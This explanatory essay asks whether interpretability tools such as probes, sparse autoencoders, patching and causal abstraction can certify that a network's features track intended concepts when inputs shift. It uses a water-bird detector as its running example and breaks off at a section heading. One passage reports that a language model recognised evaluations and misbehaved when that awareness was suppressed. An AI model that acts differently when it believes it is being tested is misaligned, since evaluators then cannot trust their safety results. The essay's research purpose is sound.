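# Whether mechanistic interpretability can certify that a network's internal features match intended concepts when inputs shift

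## How researchers read the inside of a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers and computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of parameters, and nobody writes down what any of them is for.

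The usual way to check a network is to run it on inputs that were not in its training data and count the right answers. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give the same outputs on every test input while one relies on something that will still work on other inputs and the other relies on a shortcut. Much of the interest in looking inside networks comes from the hope of telling the two apart before the shortcut fails. A small image classifier can show what that would involve.

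### A detector for water birds

Suppose someone trains a network to detect whether a photograph contains a water bird. The training photographs show water birds, such as gulls and ducks, and land birds, such as woodpeckers and sparrows, all correctly labeled. Nearly every water bird is over water, since people tend to photograph them there. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's answers agree with the labels. A network that responded to the bird's shape would match the labels, but one that responded to the water would also match almost all of them.

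The intended concept here is the presence of a water bird, the property in the world that people want the output to track. A detector that relies on the background is using a spurious feature, one that accompanies the intended concept in the training data but may not elsewhere. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

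Now suppose a farmer installs the detector in a camera overlooking a field where geese graze. The new photographs differ from the training photographs. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it is used on. The shift does little harm if the detector responds to birds, but a detector that responds to water will miss the geese.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a real dataset, Waterbirds, along the same lines as the farmer's hypothetical detector. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) and land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, they put 95% of each type of bird on its matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. In the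 test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of those training pictures correctly but would misclassify every water bird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network on the data until it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%. When they stopped training after one pass through the pictures, the average was 93.8% and the worst combination fell to 6.7%, close to what the background rule would score (95% and zero). These results suggest that the network relies on the background, although they don't establish what it computes. They also show that including a few exceptions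 in the training data doesn't fix the problem, because a network can fit them perfectly and still fail on new cases of the same kind.

The problem persists in newer work. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background for a network trained on an ordinary random selection of Waterbirds pictures. *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version of the dataset in which every training water bird is over water and every training land bird is over land, so the labels contain no information about whether people meant the bird or the background.

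Sagawa and colleagues could measure the failure because they already suspected that the network relied on the background and had made test pictures to expose this. The farmer has no such pictures, which is why it would help to look inside the network.

### Activations, neurons and features

A network processes a photograph in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using parameters that stay fixed once training ends, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which change with each photograph. If a layer produces *d* numbers, its activations for one photograph form a vector *h*, a point in *d*-dimensional space.

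A neuron corresponds to one position in that list, and early researchers tried to read networks one neuron at a time. Ideally, a neuron's value would be high whenever a water bird is present and near zero otherwise, and forcing that value up or down would move the output towards or away from "water bird". Real neurons rarely behave this way. Many respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. For example, a neuron in the bird detector might respond to both webbed feet and car headlights. Researchers call such neurons "polysemantic".

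A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a far larger number of *nearly* perpendicular directions. If only a few features are active on any one input, the network can assign each feature its own direction with only a little interference. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

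Researchers now mostly work with directions. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (or a subspace spanned by a few directions), whether or not a human label fits it. Its value on an input is the dot product of the direction with the activations. For example, if three neurons have activations of (2, 1, 5) and the feature direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. The third neuron is the most active but contributes nothing because its weight in the direction is 0.

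Directions are a useful approximation, but they probably don't capture everything a network represents. Barez and colleagues list successes, such as changing a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations, alongside representations that no single direction describes well. They also use the word "feature" more narrowly, for a structure that already corresponds to a concept. The looser sense suits the bird detector better, because there the label is in doubt. A researcher might find a direction whose value is high on photographs of water birds and name it "water bird". It could just as well be a "water background" feature, because the two would be almost perfectly correlated on the training photographs.

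### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can find a feature by starting from a concept and searching the activations for it. To train a linear probe, they label inputs by whether the concept is present and record the network's activations on each. They then fit a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts the label from the activations. The fitted weights define a direction, which is the candidate feature.

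Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe detects only correlation. They would treat a successful probe as a hypothesis to test further, because the activations can contain information about water birds that the network does not use. A flexible probe can also fit noise, so researchers train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. That check would not help the farmer, because water is a real pattern in the activations and a probe that relied on it would pass.

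A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end, with no labels at all. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Its encoder turns the activation vector *h* into a longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list:

ĥ = Dz + b

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, *D* is the dictionary (a matrix in which each column is a direction), *z* holds the sparse activations, and *b* is a constant vector called the bias. In the standard version, training minimises

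‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *z*, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises a long list of active entries. A column of the dictionary, together with its entry in *z*, is a sparse feature. Dictionaries usually have several times as many columns as *h* has dimensions, so they have room for the extra directions that superposition would imply. A close relative, the transcoder, has the same form but rebuilds the *output* of some part of the network from that part's input.

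The reconstruction is imperfect, sometimes badly so. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

This training doesn't label the columns, so researchers label them afterwards by collecting the inputs on which a sparse feature is most active and asking a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. The resulting labels can be unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can often find a plausible story for an arbitrarily chosen direction. They also cite a study in which annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an early language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. In the bird detector, for example, the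 twenty photographs with the highest values all show a gull or a duck over water, and most people would label the feature "water bird" without considering other explanations.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

To explain an output, researchers need to identify a feature, what produces it and what acts on it. They can draw a network's calculation as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose arrows carry numbers between them. A circuit is a part of that graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. In the bird detector, a circuit might run from edge and texture features in the early layers, through the feature labelled "water bird", to the final answer.

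To find a circuit, researchers first choose a behaviour and a set of inputs that bring it out. They test which nodes and arrows matter on those inputs, guess what each one does, and check the guesses with further experiments. The choice of inputs therefore shapes the result. If the inputs show water birds only over water, the circuit describes how the detector handles water birds in that setting.

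The tests of which parts matter are interventions, deliberate changes to the activations while the network is running. The simplest is ablation. Researchers set an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, let the rest of the calculation proceed, and compare the output with the normal one. They can ablate a single direction *w* by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

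h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The new vector h′ has a value of zero for that feature and is otherwise the same.

Patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, researchers run a language model on "the capital of Italy is" and save its activations, then run it on "the capital of France is" and swap in some of the saved values. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the swapped activations carry information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't show which activations carry information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

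The same procedure works on photographs. A researcher could run the bird detector on a woodpecker in a forest, patch in the value that the "water bird" feature took on a gull over the sea, and record how much the output score changes. A large change shows that the output depends on that feature, but it doesn't show what the feature tracks in the world.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers also measure how well a feature, a probe or an alarm separates the cases it should pick out from the rest. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative case, with ties counting as half. If a water-bird detector gives two water-bird photographs scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two land-bird photographs scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the water bird scores higher in three of the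 four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A feature's AUROC depends on the cases used to measure it. For example, a feature that is 1 when the background is water and 0 when it is land responds only to the background, not to the bird. As a detector of water birds, it has an AUROC of 0.95 on photographs that pair birds with backgrounds the way Sagawa and colleagues' training set does, but 0.5 on their balanced test set.

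The farmer has a detector, its training photographs, and all of these tools. Using a probe, the farmer has found a feature that is high on nearly every picture of a water bird, and ablating that feature ruins the detector's answers. Could the farmer tell from an explanation of the detector whether the feature represents water birds or water backgrounds before the first goose walks into the field?

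## What it means for a feature to match a concept, and what would certify it

Whether the farmer's feature represents water birds depends on which photographs the farmer has in mind. Its value can correlate with the presence of a water bird in one collection of photographs and not in another, so a claim that it "tracks water birds" is incomplete until someone names the collection.

To make the claim exact, let *c*(x) be 1 if photograph *x* contains a water bird and 0 if it doesn't. A feature usually takes values on a continuous scale, so the farmer also needs a cut-off. Let *f*(x) be 1 when the feature's value on *x* is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The feature matches the concept over a set of photographs if *f*(x) = *c*(x) for every photograph in the set. It matches over a distribution *P* to within an error ε if

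P(f(x) ≠ c(x)) ≤ ε

The chance that the feature and the concept disagree on a photograph drawn at random from *P* is at most ε.

By this definition, a feature that responds only to the background matches "water bird" to within 5% on the Waterbirds training pictures but only to within 50% on the balanced test set. It fails to detect any goose pictured in a field with no water visible.

A cut-off can hide differences between features. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares a score T with a mixed score T + αN. T is 1 when the intended concept, here a water bird, is present and 0 otherwise. N is 1 when a correlated attribute, such as a water background, is present and 0 otherwise, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6, the mixed score is 1 or 1.6 for water birds and 0 or 0.6 for land birds. Both scores therefore rank every water bird above every land bird, giving an AUROC of 1,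 and a cut-off of 0.8 on either score separates the two groups perfectly. But the mixed score also changes when only the background does, which matters if its size is read as a degree of confidence.

A larger α causes worse errors. Suppose α is 1.5 and the training photographs show every water bird over water and every land bird over land. The mixed score still has an AUROC of 1 in training, but a woodpecker beside a lake would score 1.5, higher than a goose on grass, which would score 1.

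### Decodability, causal use and faithfulness

Much of the evidence researchers offer for a feature's label would look the same whether or not the feature matched the concept on new inputs. The most common kind is decodability, meaning a probe can predict the concept from the activations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe on a representation that didn't contain the feature behind the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose as the concept and the task became more correlated in the data, because the probe was using the task feature instead.

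Klein measured a similar effect in two language models, partly with restaurant reviews. The intended concept was the reviewer's opinion of the service, which agreed with their opinion of the food in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then compared pairs of new reviews that differed only in what they said about the food. For probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically tied with the most accurate one, this difference in food comments moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. Accuracy was a poor guide to the problem, since more accurate probes were less sensitive to the wrong attribute in some of Klein's datasets and more sensitive in others.

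When Klein trained probes on reviews in which the two opinions were uncorrelated, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%. The edits were imperfect, and the two language models used to screen them accepted only 41% of the restaurant pairs, though their judgments often differed. Still, edits that changed neither opinion barely changed the scores.

A network makes causal use of a feature if changing the feature's value changes the output. A probe is a separate model, and Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats its disconnect from the original network as a main limitation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what the network uses, in vision transformers that count objects. These networks cut a picture into squares and keep a separate activation vector for each. In the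 middle layers, replacing the vectors for squares that showed objects with vectors from another picture changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors for those squares, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a related gap for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. When researchers ablated sparse features chosen partly by how active they were, the model's behaviour flipped in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features that lined up best with the probe's direction.

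Causal use doesn't imply a match either. Ablating a water-background feature can ruin the bird detector precisely because the detector relies on water.

Faithfulness is a property of explanations, not features. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that the network actually performs. Suppose a researcher reports that a detector adds up signs of ripples, reflections and open horizon and outputs "water bird" when the total is high. If the network does work this way, the explanation is faithful, even though the feature it describes fails on every goose in a field. The researcher would be wrong only if they labeled that total "water bird".

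### Certificates and counterexamples

A certificate is a guarantee that a feature matches a concept to within a given error, under stated assumptions and for a stated range of inputs. A useful certificate for the farmer would guarantee that, if the field photographs come from a distribution *Q*, the feature is wrong about water birds on at most 5% of them. A probe's accuracy, a convincing set of example photographs or a successful ablation can be evidence for that conclusion, but none of them puts an upper bound on the error.

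Refuting a match takes much less evidence than proving one. If someone claims that the feature matches the concept on every photograph the field camera could take, one photograph of a goose on which the feature's value is below the cut-off disproves the claim. No list of agreements can prove it, because for any 10,000 photographs on which the feature agrees with the concept, some other feature has the same values on all of them and the wrong value on the next one. Agreement can prove a match only over a set small enough to check completely, such as the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures.

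Claims that allow some error are harder to refute. A feature that matches a concept to within 5% can miss an occasional goose, so a critic would need enough misses to show that the true error rate is above 5%.

### How far a match carries over to new photographs

Certificates for unseen photographs are possible if the new photographs aren't too different from the old ones. Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the field distribution, and let *D* be the set of photographs on which the feature and the concept disagree. Call the training disagreement *e*, so that P(D) = e. Suppose also that no photograph is more than *w* times as likely in the field as in training, so that Q(x) ≤ w·P(x) for every *x*. Adding up over the photographs in *D* gives

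Q(D) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ w·P(x) = w·P(D) = w·e

so the feature disagrees with the concept on at most a fraction *w·e* of the field photographs. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive this inequality on the way to a broader result. They show that if an algorithm can learn a class of concepts efficiently without a shift, it can also do so with one, at the price of a number of examples that grows polynomially with *w*. The concept itself has to stay fixed, so a goose must count as a water bird in both places. Statisticians call this kind of change, in the inputs but not in how labels depend on them, covariate shift.

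For the background feature on Waterbirds, the bound is exact. Pictures with the wrong background are 10 times as common in the balanced test set as in training (50% versus 5%), provided the mix of water birds and land birds stays the same and the pictures within each combination are otherwise alike. The feature has *e* = 0.05, so the bound is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The feature is wrong on half the test pictures, which matches the bound because all its errors fall on the pictures that became more common.

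The farmer doesn't know *e* and has to estimate it from a sample. If the true rate of disagreement is π, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent photographs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for π gives a 95% upper limit:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the formula for that case, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates it as 3/*n*. With 3,000 training photographs and no disagreements, the upper limit is about 0.001. If *w* is 50, the farmer can be 95% confident that the feature is wrong on at most 50 × 0.001 = 5% of field photographs. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 15,000 training photographs with no disagreements.

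Those photographs must be fresh draws from the training distribution, not ones used to choose the feature. If the farmer had tried 1,000 candidate features and kept one that made no mistakes, the 95% limit would have to hold for all 1,000 at once. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/1,000 in the formula ensures this, but raises the limit on *e* to about 0.0033 and the limit in the field to about 16%. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have far more than 1,000 columns.

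Finding *w* is much harder. We can calculate it for Waterbirds because the dataset's makers chose the proportions, but we can't do that for the farmer's field, where nobody set them. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio between the two distributions either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

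Even a mild shift can leave the ratio without an upper limit. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both collections, and field photographs are one standard deviation brighter on average. For a photograph *x* standard deviations brighter than the training average, the ratio is exp(x − ½), which is about 12 at *x* = 3 and 90 at *x* = 5. The ratio keeps growing with *x*, so no finite *w* covers every photograph, but the farmer can use *w* = 50 and count every photograph with a higher ratio as an error. About 0.03% of field photographs have a ratio above 50, so the bound rises from 5% to 5.03%. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) likewise identifies the rare inputs with very large ratios as crucial for controlling the error.

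The ratio depends on all of a photograph's millions of pixels, so a new camera with slightly different noise could make *w* enormous without changing how the feature responds to geese. The bound can therefore be far too pessimistic, and tightening it requires showing that the feature ignores the differences that don't matter.

### When the training data never covered the new photographs

If geese on grass had no chance of appearing in the training data, no finite *w* exists for them, so the bound no longer applies and no other derivation could restore it from the same data. In the version of Waterbirds where every water bird appears over water and every land bird over land, a bird feature and a background feature agree on every possible training picture, but only the bird feature is correct on water birds over land. Any procedure that uses only a feature's values on training pictures must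 rate the two features the same. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible answers equally well.

Learning theorists have reached similar conclusions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) observes that without further assumptions, more training data may not give the right estimate of the error on inputs that the training distribution doesn't cover. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes tasks that are difficult even when the training distribution does cover the new inputs, and no input is more than twice as common in the new distribution as in training. In these tasks, if an algorithm must choose its answer from a fixed class of rules, no amount of labelled training data makes up for having no sample from the new distribution. Even unlabelled photographs from the field would help the farmer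 by showing that the background had changed.

Looking inside the network may still help, because two features that agree on every training image can come from different computations. However, interventions can also fail to rule out rival explanations.

### What the evidence can single out

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should state claims about a network's internals in the language of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. In this language, an estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. An equivalence class is a group of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses that fit the evidence give it the same value, even if they disagree about everything else.

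For the farmer, the estimand is the share of field photographs on which the feature and the concept disagree. If the training photographs show water birds only over water, "the feature tracks birds" and "the feature tracks water" fit them equally well. The two hypotheses imply very different error rates in the field, so the estimand isn't identifiable from those photographs. The training error rate is identifiable because it is zero under both hypotheses.

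*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds that methods across the field can support more than one explanation of the same evidence. Many different probes or sparse autoencoders can fit the same data, as is true of machine learning models in general, and circuit discovery can return several circuits that account for the same behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues use a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort out which questions a given experiment can answer. Their example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

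| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result licenses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
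| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have produced a refusal? | On this run, that change would have produced a refusal. | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

An association between the activations *h* and whether the model refuses, *y*, means that p(y | h) differs from p(y). An intervention concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), the distribution of *y* when a researcher sets the activations to h′ instead of waiting for them to occur. This can differ from p(y | h = h′) because something in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. In that case *h* predicts refusal, but setting *h* by hand doesn't change whether the model refuses.

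The counterfactual rung may add less for neural networks than it does for medicine, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't rerun a patient's year without the drug. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the effect has a single correct value once researchers have fully specified the model and the intervention. Joshi and colleagues maintain that a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed while the activation changes, which patching doesn't supply. They say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning give the same answer.

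Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them supports. The proportion is rough because language models did most of the classifying, and seven of them agreed only moderately on which rung a claim's wording belonged to (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

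Causal evidence from changing activations doesn't settle whether a feature matches a concept. A researcher could know exactly how a feature makes a model refuse a thousand prompts without knowing whether it tracks harmful requests or requests that mention weapons. To find out, the researcher has to vary the input, for example by making a harmless request for advice on cleaning a museum's cannon. Joshi and colleagues count such changes to the prompt as interventions too, and Klein's edits to the food opinions in restaurant reviews are an example.

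### Concepts that always vary together

Joshi and colleagues argue that what people can learn about a network depends on the variations they can observe or produce. If two concepts always change together, nobody can tell which one a feature tracks, so varying the input only helps if someone can change one concept without the other. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does.

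A little algebra shows why. Let *b* be 1 when a photograph shows a water bird and *g* be 1 when the background is water, with both 0 otherwise. Consider features of the form

z = a·b + (1 − a)·g

with *a* anywhere from 0 to 1. If *b* = *g* on every training photograph, then *z* = *b* there whatever *a* is, so the photographs contain no information about *a*. For a goose in a dry field, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0, which makes *z* equal to *a*. Its value on the goose could be anything from 0 to 1.

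Methods that come with a proof have the same limit. Joshi and colleagues discuss the sparse shift autoencoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns from the differences between paired texts. If the pairs vary enough, a theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the method won't recover either one separately.

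Labels that people choose by hand have this weakness too. A feature that correlates with honesty in one set of examples may correlate equally well with formality if the honest examples happen to be more formal. Joshi and colleagues recommend treating a label as belonging to both the feature and the examples used to choose it, and testing the feature on other examples where the concepts don't occur together.

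### Whether a method that works needs a guarantee

Some researchers think this standard is too strict, and that a method that works needs no proof of what it has identified. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends judging methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the existing tests of its developer, Anthropic, but had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. A very incomplete understanding of the model's internals was enough to get this result.

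Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task carries over to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail the real one. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail under distribution shift. With an identifiability result, people at least know which assumption a method depends on, such as enough independent variation between two concepts, and can check it before they deploy the method.

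Google DeepMind shares part of this worry. It warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, and it urges researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution. The remaining disagreement is about whether passing such tests is enough, which seems to depend on the conclusion someone wants to draw. The Sonnet result, for example, overturned a reassuring misbehaviour rate of zero. A few cases of misbehaviour are enough to do that, provided the subtraction didn't cause them, even if nobody knows exactly what the direction represents.

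Concluding that a model is safe because a monitor flags nothing is a different matter, since that is a claim about unseen inputs. On this point Joshi and colleagues have the better argument, but their remedy is largely untested. They acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether their framework can predict which shifts will make a method fail.

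## What interventions on a network show, and what they leave undecided

An intervention can show that the network uses a feature, which a probe can't. If the farmer changes only the value of one feature and the detector's output switches from "land bird" to "water bird", some later part of the detector must respond to that feature. A correlation in the training photographs couldn't produce the switch by itself.

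Researchers can also use interventions to test a whole explanation. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing both turn an explanation into predictions about what the network will do after someone changes its activations.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The algorithm has variables people can understand, and the claim is that certain activations in the network play the same role as one of them.

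Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes a good small example. The input is two pairs of items, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this first works out *L*, whether the left pair matches, and *R*, whether the right pair matches. It then answers "yes" if *L* and *R* are equal. To test whether a network does the same, a researcher would:

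1. Guess where the network stores *L*, such as in certain activations of its first layer.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be A A, B C, so *L* is true, *R* is false and the answer is "no". Let the source be D E, F F, so *L* is false, *R* is true and the answer is again "no".
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if *L* had its value from the source. Both *L* and *R* would be false, so the answer would be "yes".
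4. Run the network on the source, save the activations that supposedly store *L*, and swap them in while the network runs on the base. If the network answers "yes", it agrees with the algorithm.

The fourth step is an interchange intervention, also called patching. This pair of inputs is a good test because the network should normally answer "no" to both. If the swapped activations held the source's final answer instead of *L*, the network would still answer "no".

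The researcher repeats this with many pairs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that an IIA of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour, but only under the interventions performed.

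The variable may not sit in any particular neurons, so researchers often use a method called distributed alignment search to find it. They apply a reversible map φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and undo the map:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with some coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Training adjusts the map φ to maximize interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) while the network's own parameters stay fixed. In the original version, φ is essentially a rotation, so each swapped coordinate corresponds to a direction in the activations.

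### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* concentrates on changes that should have no effect. If a hypothesis about a network is correct, researchers should be able to replace certain activations without changing the network's behaviour.

Suppose the farmer thinks that one feature in a layer encodes whether a photograph shows a water bird, and that nothing else in the layer matters. To test this on a photograph of a duck, the farmer would replace the feature's value with its value from a randomly chosen photograph of another water bird, and replace the rest of the layer's activations with those from any photograph. If the hypothesis is right, the detector should do about as well as before.

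Researchers can score the result with the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Suppose the loss is normally 0.1, rises to 0.16 after the replacements, and would be 0.7 if the answers had nothing to do with the photographs. The hypothesis then recovers (0.7 − 0.16) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 90% of the network's performance.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) describes the full method, which evaluates hypotheses about what information is in every part of a model and how the model combines it. Patching a feature can change the output even when the explanation that includes the feature leaves out most of what the network does. Causal scrubbing would expose that omission.

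### When "bird" and "water" never come apart

Both methods swap activations between inputs, so their results depend on which inputs researchers choose. The table shows four features that a bird detector might contain, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

| Photograph | Tracks the bird | Tracks the water | Needs both | Needs either | Separates "bird" from "water"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea (bird, water) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
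| Woodpecker in a forest (no bird, land) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Goose in a dry field (bird, land) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Woodpecker beside a lake (no bird, water) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

("Bird" here means a water bird.)

In the harsher version of Waterbirds, only the first two rows occur in training. If the farmer swaps the feature's value from a gull into a woodpecker, all four hypotheses predict that the answer becomes "water bird", and they all predict "land bird" for the reverse swap. They therefore have the same IIA whatever the network does, and more swaps of the same kind wouldn't change that. Causal scrubbing has the same problem, because replacing a photograph with another of a water bird is the same as replacing it with another of water when the two sets of photographs are identical.

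The goose in the dry field separates "bird" from "water" but not from "either". We need both of the last two rows to tell all four features apart. In an interchange intervention, the goose also has to be the *source*, because if it is the base, the swap overwrites the value that would have distinguished the hypotheses.

A few exceptions in the data can still leave a wrong explanation with a high score. In the ordinary Waterbirds training set, 5% of each type of bird appears on the wrong background. Suppose a network relies on a single feature that tracks only the background, and a researcher claims that the feature tracks the bird. After each swap, the network's answer follows the source's background, while the researcher's algorithm predicts an answer based on the source's bird. The two agree for 95% of sources drawn from the training set, so the wrong explanation gets an IIA of 0.95, compared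 with 0.5 on the balanced test set.

An IIA of 0.95 would normally look excellent. Wu and colleagues say that 100% is uncommon in practice and cite around 85% for the language model Alpaca as an example of the method working well. Researchers who average over training-like inputs could easily attribute the remaining 5% to noise.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a parallel example from translation in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male person in it is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el" could be responding to male people or to doctors, and only the response to doctors would be a bias.

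### Several explanations of one small network

The problem in the bird example is that some inputs are missing, but several explanations can survive even when researchers test every input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of networks small enough to search almost completely.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which takes two inputs and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One of the many ways to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then return 1 if either holds. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

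The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested each of its possible circuits by deleting everything else and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 in total.

They also started from the algorithm, taking only two candidates and searching the network for places where the intermediate steps might be. Both candidates fitted, and 159 different mappings had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even after they discarded mappings that were less economical versions of others.

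As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

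XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, and the circuits give the right answer on all of them. The rival explanations differ in what they say happens inside the network, but not in the answer they predict for some fifth input. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect score doesn't single out one mechanism, which is a different failure from mistaking water for birds. It matters to the farmer when two mechanisms that agree on the training photographs give different answers in the field.

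It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone, but they couldn't search the rest of the network. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would go away with size. They also consider the view that several explanations are fine if each helps people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but someone who wants a prediction about new inputs needs the surviving explanations to agree on those inputs.

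### What a flexible mapping can fit

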